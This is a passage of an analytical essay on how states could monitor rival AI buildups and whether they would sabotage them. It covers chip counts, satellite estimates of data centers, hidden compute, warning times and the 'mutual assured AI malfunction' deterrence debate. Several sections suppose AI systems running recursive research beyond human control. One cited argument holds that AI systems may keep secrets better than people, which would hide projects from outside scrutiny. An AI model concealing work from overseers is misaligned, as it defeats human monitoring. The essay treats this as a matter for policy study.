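In the example, better surveillance lowered the risk of attack across all pairs of rivals from 5 percent to 4 percent and prevented 35 programs. A historian who studied only discovered programs could conclude, wrongly, that better surveillance caused attacks, because rivals attacked 50 percent of those programs under poor surveillance and 80 percent under good surveillance. Early and Gartzke's study is less exposed to this mistake because it includes pairs at peace. Fuhrmann and Kreps could study only programs that were eventually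 discovered. Programs like the 30 undiscovered ones in the example would be missing from their data, along with any evidence of why secrecy had worked.

Leaders also do not record every attack they consider, and states keep some records closed for decades. A data set of seriously considered attacks is therefore likely to contain more cases from countries with open archives, such as the United States, than from countries without them. Predictions about China or Russia based on such data may be less reliable as a result.

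Most of the evidence about weapons programs comes from nuclear ones, where the scarce ingredient is a physical material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, seal its containers and notice when some is missing. Enrichment also needs specialized plants, so an attacker can destroy machines that take years to replace, even if the engineers' knowledge survives. Software has no physical stock comparable to the 440.9 kilograms of uranium, because a state can copy a trained AI model without reducing the original. An inspector who found one copy would not know whether there were others.

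## How visible is an AI buildup, and how much warning would it give?

Chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium, because only a few factories can make the best ones, and large numbers of them need buildings and power supplies that satellites can photograph. But to judge how dangerous a rival will become, a state must also learn which models the rival is training, what those models can do and how soon they will change the rival's armed forces. Outsiders have less evidence at each of these steps.

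### Counting chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that few companies make the parts and machines needed for advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Outsiders can therefore estimate fairly well how many chips exist. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for.

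Memory also limits what a rival's own factories can produce. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these advantages would leave Huawei producing about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. An analyst could therefore be badly wrong about smuggling and still be confident that Huawei was not secretly outproducing Nvidia. In 1958, American officials had no comparable way to set an upper limit on Soviet missile production.

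These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies use abroad. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) warned that cloud computing could let foreign computing power "leak" into China, since a company can rent chips in another country without importing them. Satellite photographs of a data center don't show who is renting its chips.

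Since November 19, the United States has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a November 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Washington should learn more from the license applications about who uses which chips. But the rule could both slow Chinese AI and make it harder to watch, because Chinese companies that lose access to these data centers may move their work to ones at home, where American officials can see less of it.

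### Measuring a data center from outside

The largest AI data centers are very hard to miss. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the biggest in November 2026. It could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware, more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

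Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers arrive at such figures. They find candidate sites through news reports, company announcements, social media posts and existing databases, then study permits and satellite photographs of each site. They look in the photographs for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power the hardware inside can use. The researchers estimate the site's computing capacity from that power and the likely type of chip, and express it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

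This method's estimate for a Google site in Omaha almost exactly matched a figure in a permit. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the researchers first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI thinks about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If it estimates a site at 1,000 megawatts, the true figure is probably between about 700 and 1,400.

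A data center's power can be a misleading guide to its computing capacity when two countries use different chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, about 18 percent of Colossus 2's power. But the site has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An analyst who compared only power would have overestimated the Chinese site's relative computing capacity by a factor of about 2.6.

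Estimates also go out of date quickly. Since 2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. At those rates, the power record grows by a factor of about 2.3 in a year and the computing record by a factor of about 3.3.

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where many local governments publish permits online. China can therefore study the American buildup more easily than the United States can study China's. The United States was also the more open rival during the missile gap, when it greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. Intelligence agencies can presumably see more than a nonprofit can, but the think tank IFP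 recommends that American agencies develop their own means of monitoring computing power, which suggests that it thinks their monitoring could be better.

### How large could a secret project be?

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that searches satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment at smaller sites looks much like that of a hospital or hotel.

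From this and other evidence, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Searching for small sites also produces more false alarms, because many more buildings could be hiding one. Suppose software flags nine in ten hidden sites but also one ordinary building in a thousand. If ten hidden sites stand among a million similar buildings, the software will flag nine of them along with about 1,000 ordinary buildings. Investigators would need another source of evidence to narrow the list.

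The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power from a future agreement with the United States without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate, quoted in a comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement. The range is an 80 percent confidence interval, and the group says its members had different intuitions about the question.

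*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, reports that the two governments could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten discuss. According to the essay, a hidden program with that share would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The estimate assumes that the program would have to rely on a small share of the world's chips. Much better algorithms would shorten both the time it needs and the warning time.

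All these estimates concern how much could stay hidden. How likely a given project is to be found also depends on the people who know about it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews among the ways to detect secret work. If each person who knows about a project has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it in a year, a project with 1,000 staff has about a 63 percent chance of exposure that year, and one with 50 staff has about a 5 percent chance. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that AI systems may eventually do much of the research and may be better than people at keeping secrets. If so, future projects could be harder to expose than past ones of the same size.

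### What is the building for?

A rival cannot learn what is running inside a data center just by finding it. Epoch AI often does not even know which company is using a site, or how much of it.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is secretly training military models. With such a program, the rival would build a large new data center 90 percent of the time. Without the program, it would still build one for commercial reasons 80 percent of the time. Seeing the data center should then raise the analyst's estimate only to about 33 percent. Photographs are nearly conclusive evidence that the data center exists, but very weak evidence of its purpose. In Debs and Monteiro's model, by contrast, evidence of arming is conclusive.

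A government could also gain on its rivals without building anything. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that pooling computing resources under one organization would probably move the growth of training runs forward by about a year. Satellite images would show no new construction. Rivals might still notice that customers had lost access to rented chips, but they would have to infer why.

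### DeepSeek and the limits of counting hardware

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best released model, then less than two months old, on many reasoning tests. Many investors had assumed that competing at this level required far more chips than DeepSeek seemed to have, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

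DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 Nvidia chips in less than two months. This count leaves out earlier experiments and the company's other chips, so it understates what DeepSeek needed to develop the model. But a cluster of that size draws only about 2 megawatts, well below the level at which the satellite software stopped finding sites. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces the company to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI for trading. Such funds often run their own data centers, so it was not obvious that High-Flyer would produce a leading AI lab.

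DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and V3 in December, and specialists had noticed both. As at Pearl Harbor, the signals were available, but most people did not see what they meant. DeepSeek, however, was not trying to surprise anyone. The world learned about R1 because the company gave the model away, whereas a military laboratory that made the same advance would have had strong reasons to keep it secret.

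Explanations differ for why the gap between American and Chinese models is narrow. The researcher Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese labs have less computing power than their American competitors, so they have turned to better algorithms and engineering. Anthropic, which competes with those labs, says they have kept up by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by training their models to imitate American ones. Both explanations may be true, and under either one, an estimate based only on the chips known to be in China would put Chinese models further behind than they are.

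Hardware still matters, because a method that saves chips can help a rival that has many more of them. A state with more computing power can also run more experiments and more copies of a finished model. Chip counts are therefore a better guide to how widely a state could use AI than to whether it has a particular capability.

They also do not reduce the larger uncertainty, which is about software efficiency. An analyst might be able to estimate a rival's hardware to within a factor of 1.4 but the efficiency of its software only to within a factor of 3. Under standard assumptions about independent errors, the combined estimate would be accurate to within a factor of about 3.2. Perfect knowledge of the hardware would improve that only to 3.

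### What labs know before anyone else

Companies usually test and use a model internally before they release it, so a public release shows what a lab can do only after a delay. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before government officials knew it existed. It recommends that companies report their models' capabilities to their own governments. A foreign government would not receive those reports and would have to rely on leaks, spies or public tests.

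Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI labs, recently told the American government that they had discovered weaknesses of obvious strategic value in cryptography, which protects military messages, bank transfers and much else. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. The labs had restricted access to the findings.

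A satellite would have shown the same data centers before and after the discovery. Foreign governments now know that the weaknesses exist, but they may not know whether their own systems are exposed, because the labs have closely guarded the details. A state that had made the discovery might have told nobody and, by Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning, might have waited years for a conflict important enough to justify using it. The absence of attacks would therefore not have shown its rivals that they were safe.

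The best early evidence of rapid gains in AI capability would come from inside the labs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that nobody has real-time indicators that would give early warning of such gains. It suggests that labs track how much of their own programming and experimental work AI agents complete. These figures could show research speeding up months before a new model appeared. But they are commercial secrets, and a government that got them from its own companies would be unlikely to share them with a rival.

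### From a model to a weapon

Outsiders can see more once AI changes what a military buys. New drones appear in factories and exercises, and new submarines spend years in shipyards. But an old drone with much better software looks the same in a photograph, and a tool for attacking computer networks may leave no trace until someone uses it.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are deeply intertwined and often do the same things. Monitoring one without the other would therefore require access to a state's military and economic secrets. Nuclear technology is easier to monitor because it has a narrower range of uses and its infrastructure is visible.

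There is also no agreed sign that AI has become dangerous. *AI 2040*, a critical response to the AI Futures Project's plan, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which radar can detect missiles soon after launch. With AI, the comparable warning would be a judgment by experts who often disagree. A government might therefore have all the evidence it would ever get and still be unsure whether it was time to act, which would weaken any threat to sabotage a rival's program.

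### Comparing the clocks

Whether an outsider has years of warning or none depends on which part of the process takes longest.

| Step | Typical time | Earliest likely outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Build a large data center | Just over 1 year to about 3.6 years | Land clearing |
| Train a model on existing chips | Weeks to months | Often none |
| Produce a new generation of models | About 6 months to 2 years | Usually the public release |
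| Adapt a model for network attacks | Perhaps weeks to months | Often none before use |
| Build a nuclear submarine | More than 5 years | Work at the shipyard |

*Approximate times for the steps between an AI buildup and its military effects.*

The construction times come from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which also reports that many sites should reach full capacity within two years. The gap between model generations is harder to define. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to foreign data centers. That implies a current gap of about six months. The gap is about two years if only the largest advances are counted, such as the step from OpenAI's GPT-4 to its o3 reasoning model.

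Capabilities can change a great deal within one budget cycle. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. Humans could solve all of the environments, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup. A government that began an eight-month study of AI's military uses in March would have ended up describing systems much weaker than those available when it finished. The scores don't measure what a model could do in a war, though, and *The Closing Window* points out that test results are hard to turn into a level of risk.

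Suppose training a model takes three months, adapting it for network attacks takes another three, and the developer releases it publicly in month nine. If the developer must first build a data center, construction takes 24 months and a rival notices it in month three. If the military advantage depends on new submarines, building them takes five years after training.

| Path to a military advantage | Rival first notices | Advantage takes effect | Warning time |
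|---|---|---|---|
| New data center, then network attacks | Month 3 | Month 30 | 27 months |
| Existing data center, then network attacks | Month 9 | Month 6 | None (3 months late) |
| Existing data center, then new submarines | Month 9 | Month 63 | 54 months |

*Warning times in an invented example, counted from the start of each project.*

In the first case, the rival has more than two years of strategic warning that its opponent will have more computing power, but it may not learn that this power is meant for network attacks until the attacks begin. The second case should worry governments more, because the chips are already in place and the advantage comes entirely from software. In the third, the rival learns of the model late but still has years to respond before the submarines enter service.

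The AI Futures Project's forecast makes the second case more plausible. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026 reports that all the forecasters thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. A large data center begun in December 2026 would probably not open until 2028 or later. If the forecast is right, the machines that will produce these systems are already running or under construction, and a rival watching for new building sites will get no further warning.

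The obstacles to a disarming strike that Fearon describes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues suggest a much longer wait before AI could overturn the nuclear balance. Even if the forecast were right about software, someone would still have to build the sensors and weapons. A country could therefore have AI in 2027 that outperformed its best scientists and still lack the forces to disarm a nuclear rival for years. But AI might speed up weapons design, and it could affect cyberwarfare or intelligence work much sooner. In a paper on international security, OpenAI compares the present with the early Cold War, when new technologies forced a rethinking of security that took decades.

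The two views also imply different shifts in power. A leader who accepts the forecast and thinks software will decide wars may expect a sudden shift within a year, as in Powell's dangerous case. A leader persuaded by Fearon would expect more time to build defenses and negotiate. Karl Mueller's warning in the same volume applies to both, because leaders will act on the timetable they believe. Outsiders can't see either timetable, so the same photographs could reassure one government and alarm another.

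Sarah Kreps argues in that volume that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AI reaches human level, in which states misjudge one another. If she is right, a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Comparing the timelines supports the case for transparency more than the case for speed. Faster progress would shorten the period of confusion, but it would also leave rivals less time to respond and would not make unreleased models easier to see.

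### Will AI help states hide other weapons, or find them?

AI may also change how well states can detect weapons programs that don't involve data centers. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a contest between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect the effort. Their first group includes AI that could replace scarce specialists and manufacturing methods that need fewer conspicuous factories. The second includes better satellites and AI that searches images, trade records and other data for signs of a program.

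Commercial demand will probably keep improving general-purpose AI steadily, whether or not anyone wants it to help with weapons. Methods for detecting weapons programs tend to improve in bursts after a failure comes to light, as happened in 1991 when inspectors were found to have largely missed Iraq's nuclear weapons program.

In the model, technologies for hiding start with a score of 20 and technologies for finding with a score of 50. The hiding score then rises along an S-shaped curve toward 120. It has a ceiling because better designs cannot remove the need for physical materials. The finding score rises in jumps. The probability of detection depends on the gap between the two scores and never falls below 10 percent. States begin secret programs at an average rate of one every 20 years.

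| How fast hiding improves at first | When hiding overtakes finding | Undetected attempts in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 years | 6.3 years (not within 10) | 0.17 (0.00) |
| Doubles every 25 months | 4.4 years (7.2) | 0.26 (0.13) |
| Doubles every 7 months | 1.1 years (1.4) | 0.40 (0.39) |

*Results from the model by Allison and Herzog. Figures in parentheses assume a crash program to improve detection. Most of the overtaking times are calculated here from their equations.*

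The crash program brings three large improvements in detection, in years one, three and six. It works very well when hiding improves slowly, but in the fastest case it delays the point at which hiding gets ahead of detection by only about four months.

Allison and Herzog then assume that more states start programs when secrecy looks easy. In the fastest case, this raises the expected number of undetected attempts from 0.40 to 1.44, and the crash program cuts it to 0.90. The crash program helps more under this assumption because fewer states try when hiding gives them a smaller lead. Most of the benefit comes from deterrence, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, rather than from catching programs that have already begun.

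The scores and growth rates are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organize thinking, not as a forecast. The fastest case bases its speed on measures of AI progress, but a bomb program may not become easier to hide as quickly as AI models improve. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programs, but reply that general-purpose AI spreads more easily than specialized machinery. A state still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, and producing either usually leaves evidence.

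In the model, investigators also have only one chance to discover each attempt, although real programs take years. If the 10 percent minimum chance of discovery applied each year, investigators would find about 57 percent of programs that lasted eight years. That would make the fastest case much less alarming, though many of the discoveries might come too late to stop a bomb.

Better detection tools may not produce clearer evidence. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect but will also flood the world with disinformation and noise, which would make human sources more valuable. More noise could mean more false alarms, and in the detection game false alarms made war much more likely. AI that helped a state find more real programs could still make war more likely if it also produced enough convincing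 evidence of nonexistent ones.

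## Would a state attack a rival's AI program?

A government alarmed by a rival's AI program can speed up its own, negotiate, live with the danger or attack. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* that major powers would be willing to attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They thought no great power would let a rival alone acquire superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. They proposed using this willingness to attack as the basis for a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

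The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction. But whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat to retaliate after an attack, under MAIM a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

### How the threat would work

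The clearest trigger for an attack is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A country running thousands of such systems might pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up, or lose control of what they built.

A state that detected a recursion would begin with covert sabotage. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. The plan also calls for placing data centers in rural areas, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

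Sabotage can work only if a state notices a rival's recursion while there is still time to stop it. Suppose the state needs three months to recognize the recursion and one more to decide and strike. If the recursion takes a year to produce superintelligence, the sabotage comes eight months before that, but if it takes three months, the sabotage comes a month too late. A government that gives the three-month version a 30 percent chance therefore runs a 30 percent risk of acting too late if it waits for the recursion to start. If it can tolerate only a 5 percent risk, it has to strike before the recursion starts.

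### Could rivals see enough to act?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would often misjudge each other's progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence and start a needless conflict. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and fail to respond.

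Chips and data centers are poor indicators of a rival's progress because new algorithms and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter as much. Arnold cites DeepSeek's R1 as an example. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but they don't show that a threat of sabotage can work when neither side can see the other's program well. In the detection game, a rival with poor surveillance often struck a state that was not arming.

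Arnold also thinks AI progress could be too fast for spies and officials to follow. If each side fears a sudden breakthrough, and knows the other does too, both may want to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. This meets the objection if the projections are right, but nobody has observed a recursion, so a government deciding whether to wait would be relying on a forecast.

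A rival would also have to watch many places. At least a dozen American labs are developing advanced models, some of them at several sites, and there are more labs in Europe. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that such work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that their owners could not easily move them underground. This explains well how a rival could find the buildings, but less well how it would choose which to attack, since a recursion and a chatbot service can run on the same kind of chips.

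Arnold also objects that spying may itself provoke a conflict. A spy who can learn how close a lab is to superintelligence may also be able to steal its methods, and a state that wants to avoid sabotage has good reason to spread false information about its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI labs, and that military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when the stakes are low, so MAIM might add little to the provocation. But Hendrycks and Khoja do not address theft, which could speed up the spying state's own program and give its rival something new to fear.

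David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, raised a more basic problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025). To deter an action, a state has to draw a red line that it can monitor, and Abecassis doubts that a recursion qualifies. AI may take over research gradually. If it does 60 percent of a lab's research in spring, 75 percent in summer and 90 percent in autumn, the lab's managers may never think they have crossed a line, and a rival may never see a moment that clearly justifies an attack.

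Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has not said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. But a vague threat works less well when the target can't tell whether it applies. An attacker knows when it has taken down a power grid, while a government may not know that one of its companies has started a recursion, or may honestly disagree with its rival about whether the research still counts as human work.

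*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with spying and sabotage, which a state can manage alone, and add agreed inspections later. This avoids the circularity only if the early spying is good. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following the technical work in American projects. Arnold thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate. So at first, China might have good information on which to base its threats, while the United States might have to guess.

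The two sides come closest to agreeing on where to draw the line. MIRI recommends an earlier one, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in large data centers, because outsiders can monitor these more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines may be necessary if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence. An earlier line gives more warning but also stops more harmless work, and states would have to threaten data centers that were so far only serving customers.

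### Would sabotage deter a determined rival?

Even a state that detected a recursion in time might only delay it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one after an attack. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If a country's computing capacity doubles every year and growth resumes at the same pace after an attack, destroying half of that capacity sets the country back by about a year. In war games that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped them.

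Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, made a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that if a state gives up its program to avoid sabotage, it loses the program just as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it may as well continue and hope to keep it.

Under Debs and Monteiro's condition, a threat to the project alone works only if the project's chance of surviving, multiplied by the value of the prize, is no more than the investment. If a rival has a 90 percent chance of noticing the project in time and an 80 percent chance of stopping it once noticed, the project survives 28 percent of the time. The threat then deters only if the prize is worth no more than about 3.6 times the investment. If the prize is worth 100 times the investment, the rival would need at least a 99 percent chance of both noticing the project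 in time and stopping it.

The rival could make up for a lower chance of success by threatening more damage. At a 72 percent chance of success and a prize worth 100 times the investment, the attack would also have to destroy other things worth about 38 times the investment to deter the project. MIRI also concludes, without the arithmetic, that a threat to the project alone is probably too weak, and that a threat to more than the project is much more likely to start a war. The calculation probably underestimates how well MAIM would deter a cautious government, which might still stop for fear of losing a huge investment, but MAIM itself assumes that the prize is enormous.

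Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. The threat would make the state spend money on protection instead of research, and might push it toward safer methods than a recursion. If it protected its data centers anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have ample proof that it was belligerent. The point about cost is sound, but the one about proof is weaker, because a state has an obvious defensive reason to protect its data centers when rivals have announced that they may bomb them. Treating that protection as proof of aggression would recreate the security dilemma.

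The comparison with Iran should also make governments cautious, because the bombing in June 2025 ended most inspections there. Sabotaging an AI program could similarly drive the surviving work into smaller, more secret sites. The attacker would gain time but lose some of the visibility that MAIM depends on.

### What would leaders have to believe?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) draw on the study of preventive war to examine whether a state would attack a rival's program to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. In their framework, the decision depends on the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict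 with the rival is inevitable. The last factor matters because a government that is sure war will come has less reason to value the years of peace it would lose by fighting now.

Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion. War is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

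Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, saw a dilemma in this finding in his newsletter *Import AI 430*. Experts who explain to governments how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also give them a reason to attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AI's military potential when its rival is insecure, but expects this advice to be hard to follow because AI companies have strong reasons to promise investors dramatic results, and their claims reach more people than the government's do.

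Under Powell's rule of thumb for very patient states, leaders' beliefs about AI can greatly affect whether they should attack. If they expect AI to lower their chance of winning a war by 10 percentage points, they should attack only if the fighting would destroy less than about 9 percent of what is at stake. If they expect a drop of 90 points, the threshold rises to about 47 percent.

Suppose that an attack on data centers destroys 1 percent of what is at stake if it stays limited and 90 percent if it leads to a nuclear exchange. By the same rule, leaders who expect the small shift would accept a nuclear risk of up to about 9 percent, and leaders who expect the large one would accept about 52 percent. Real leaders would surely fear nuclear war more than this, because the rule treats a gamble as equal to its average result. The rule also assumes that the attack settles the contest. Even so,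 whether the same attack looks reckless or reasonable can depend on how large a shift leaders expect, and nobody can check that forecast.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the risk of attack to argue against racing. A government might race because it believes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both beliefs are true, its rival has the same reason to fear losing the race and may fight to avoid losing. A government can reject this argument only by claiming that its rival doesn't understand the stakes or can't do anything about them.

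Both claims have some support. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that policymakers have no experience with superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. According to IAPS, influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models like today's will lead to superintelligence. Cyberattacks may not be enough to eliminate a program, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless.

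Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to expect an attack, which they think would be especially likely if it were evident that a rival's AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion. States that feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage have started preventive wars before, and the United States was willing to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

A government's doubts about superintelligence are unreliable protection against an attack on its rival's AI program, because they would disappear just as the rival's progress became obvious. A clearer view of that progress could end the doubts sooner. A government that doubted superintelligence in January might see convincing test results in June and have only weeks to decide what to do. If it had believed in the danger two years earlier, it would have had time to negotiate or build defenses. Disbelief may therefore delay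 an attack but also make it more hurried.

The number of targets is a better reason to doubt a large attack. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But an attacker might choose a chokepoint in the supply chain instead. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years, and much of that hardware comes from Taiwan. A government could use a crisis over the island to cut off its rival's chips without striking a data center. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to end in war.

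Limited sabotage is also easier to imagine than war. A large missile strike would be obvious, but the victim of a cyberattack, a bribed engineer or a mysterious fire might never learn who was responsible, and a threat to retaliate does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage. This distinction between sabotage and war narrows the disagreement between Burdette and Demelash, who estimate the chance of war, and Hendrycks and his coauthors, who mainly expect sabotage. Both groups could be right if sabotage doesn't lead to war.

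### Who would attack whom?

MAIM is mainly about a state that attacks to stop a rival from getting superintelligence first, but Burdette and Demelash find that preventive war is relatively more likely to come from a state that already has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly.

The theory of power shifts suggests why. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a rival about as strong as itself, perhaps without being sure the rival is close to success. A state that has just got AGI may be at the height of its power and expect others to catch up, which would make it the declining state in Powell's terms. It may also have better tools for finding and sabotaging its rivals' projects.

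If this is right, the period just after a breakthrough could be more dangerous than the race before it. A state that came second would have reason to hide its efforts to catch up, and the leader would have reason to suspect hidden efforts everywhere. A clear view of the follower's activities would help the leader aim its attacks, and would help the follower only if it showed that the follower had stopped or had no program worth attacking.

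*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race to AGI as a series of interactions between two primary actors, the United States and China. It takes the early nuclear age as a precedent, since theorists developed much of game theory to work out how nuclear rivals would behave.

A two-player model can show how each side's choice to race, wait or strike depends on what it expects from the other, but it leaves out some of the countries most likely to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Even if China and the United States saw each other clearly and settled their differences, they could still face an attack from a country outside their agreement. The agreement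 could even make that country feel more threatened.

### Is a faster race safer?

The faster AI advances, the less time these fears have to build up. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps worries more about a long, ambiguous approach to AGI than a fast, observable one. Kreps cites the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The argument depends on governments being able to follow one another's progress through published test results, the scale of training and similar signs. Kreps also thinks AGI could help leaders foresee how a crisis might escalate.

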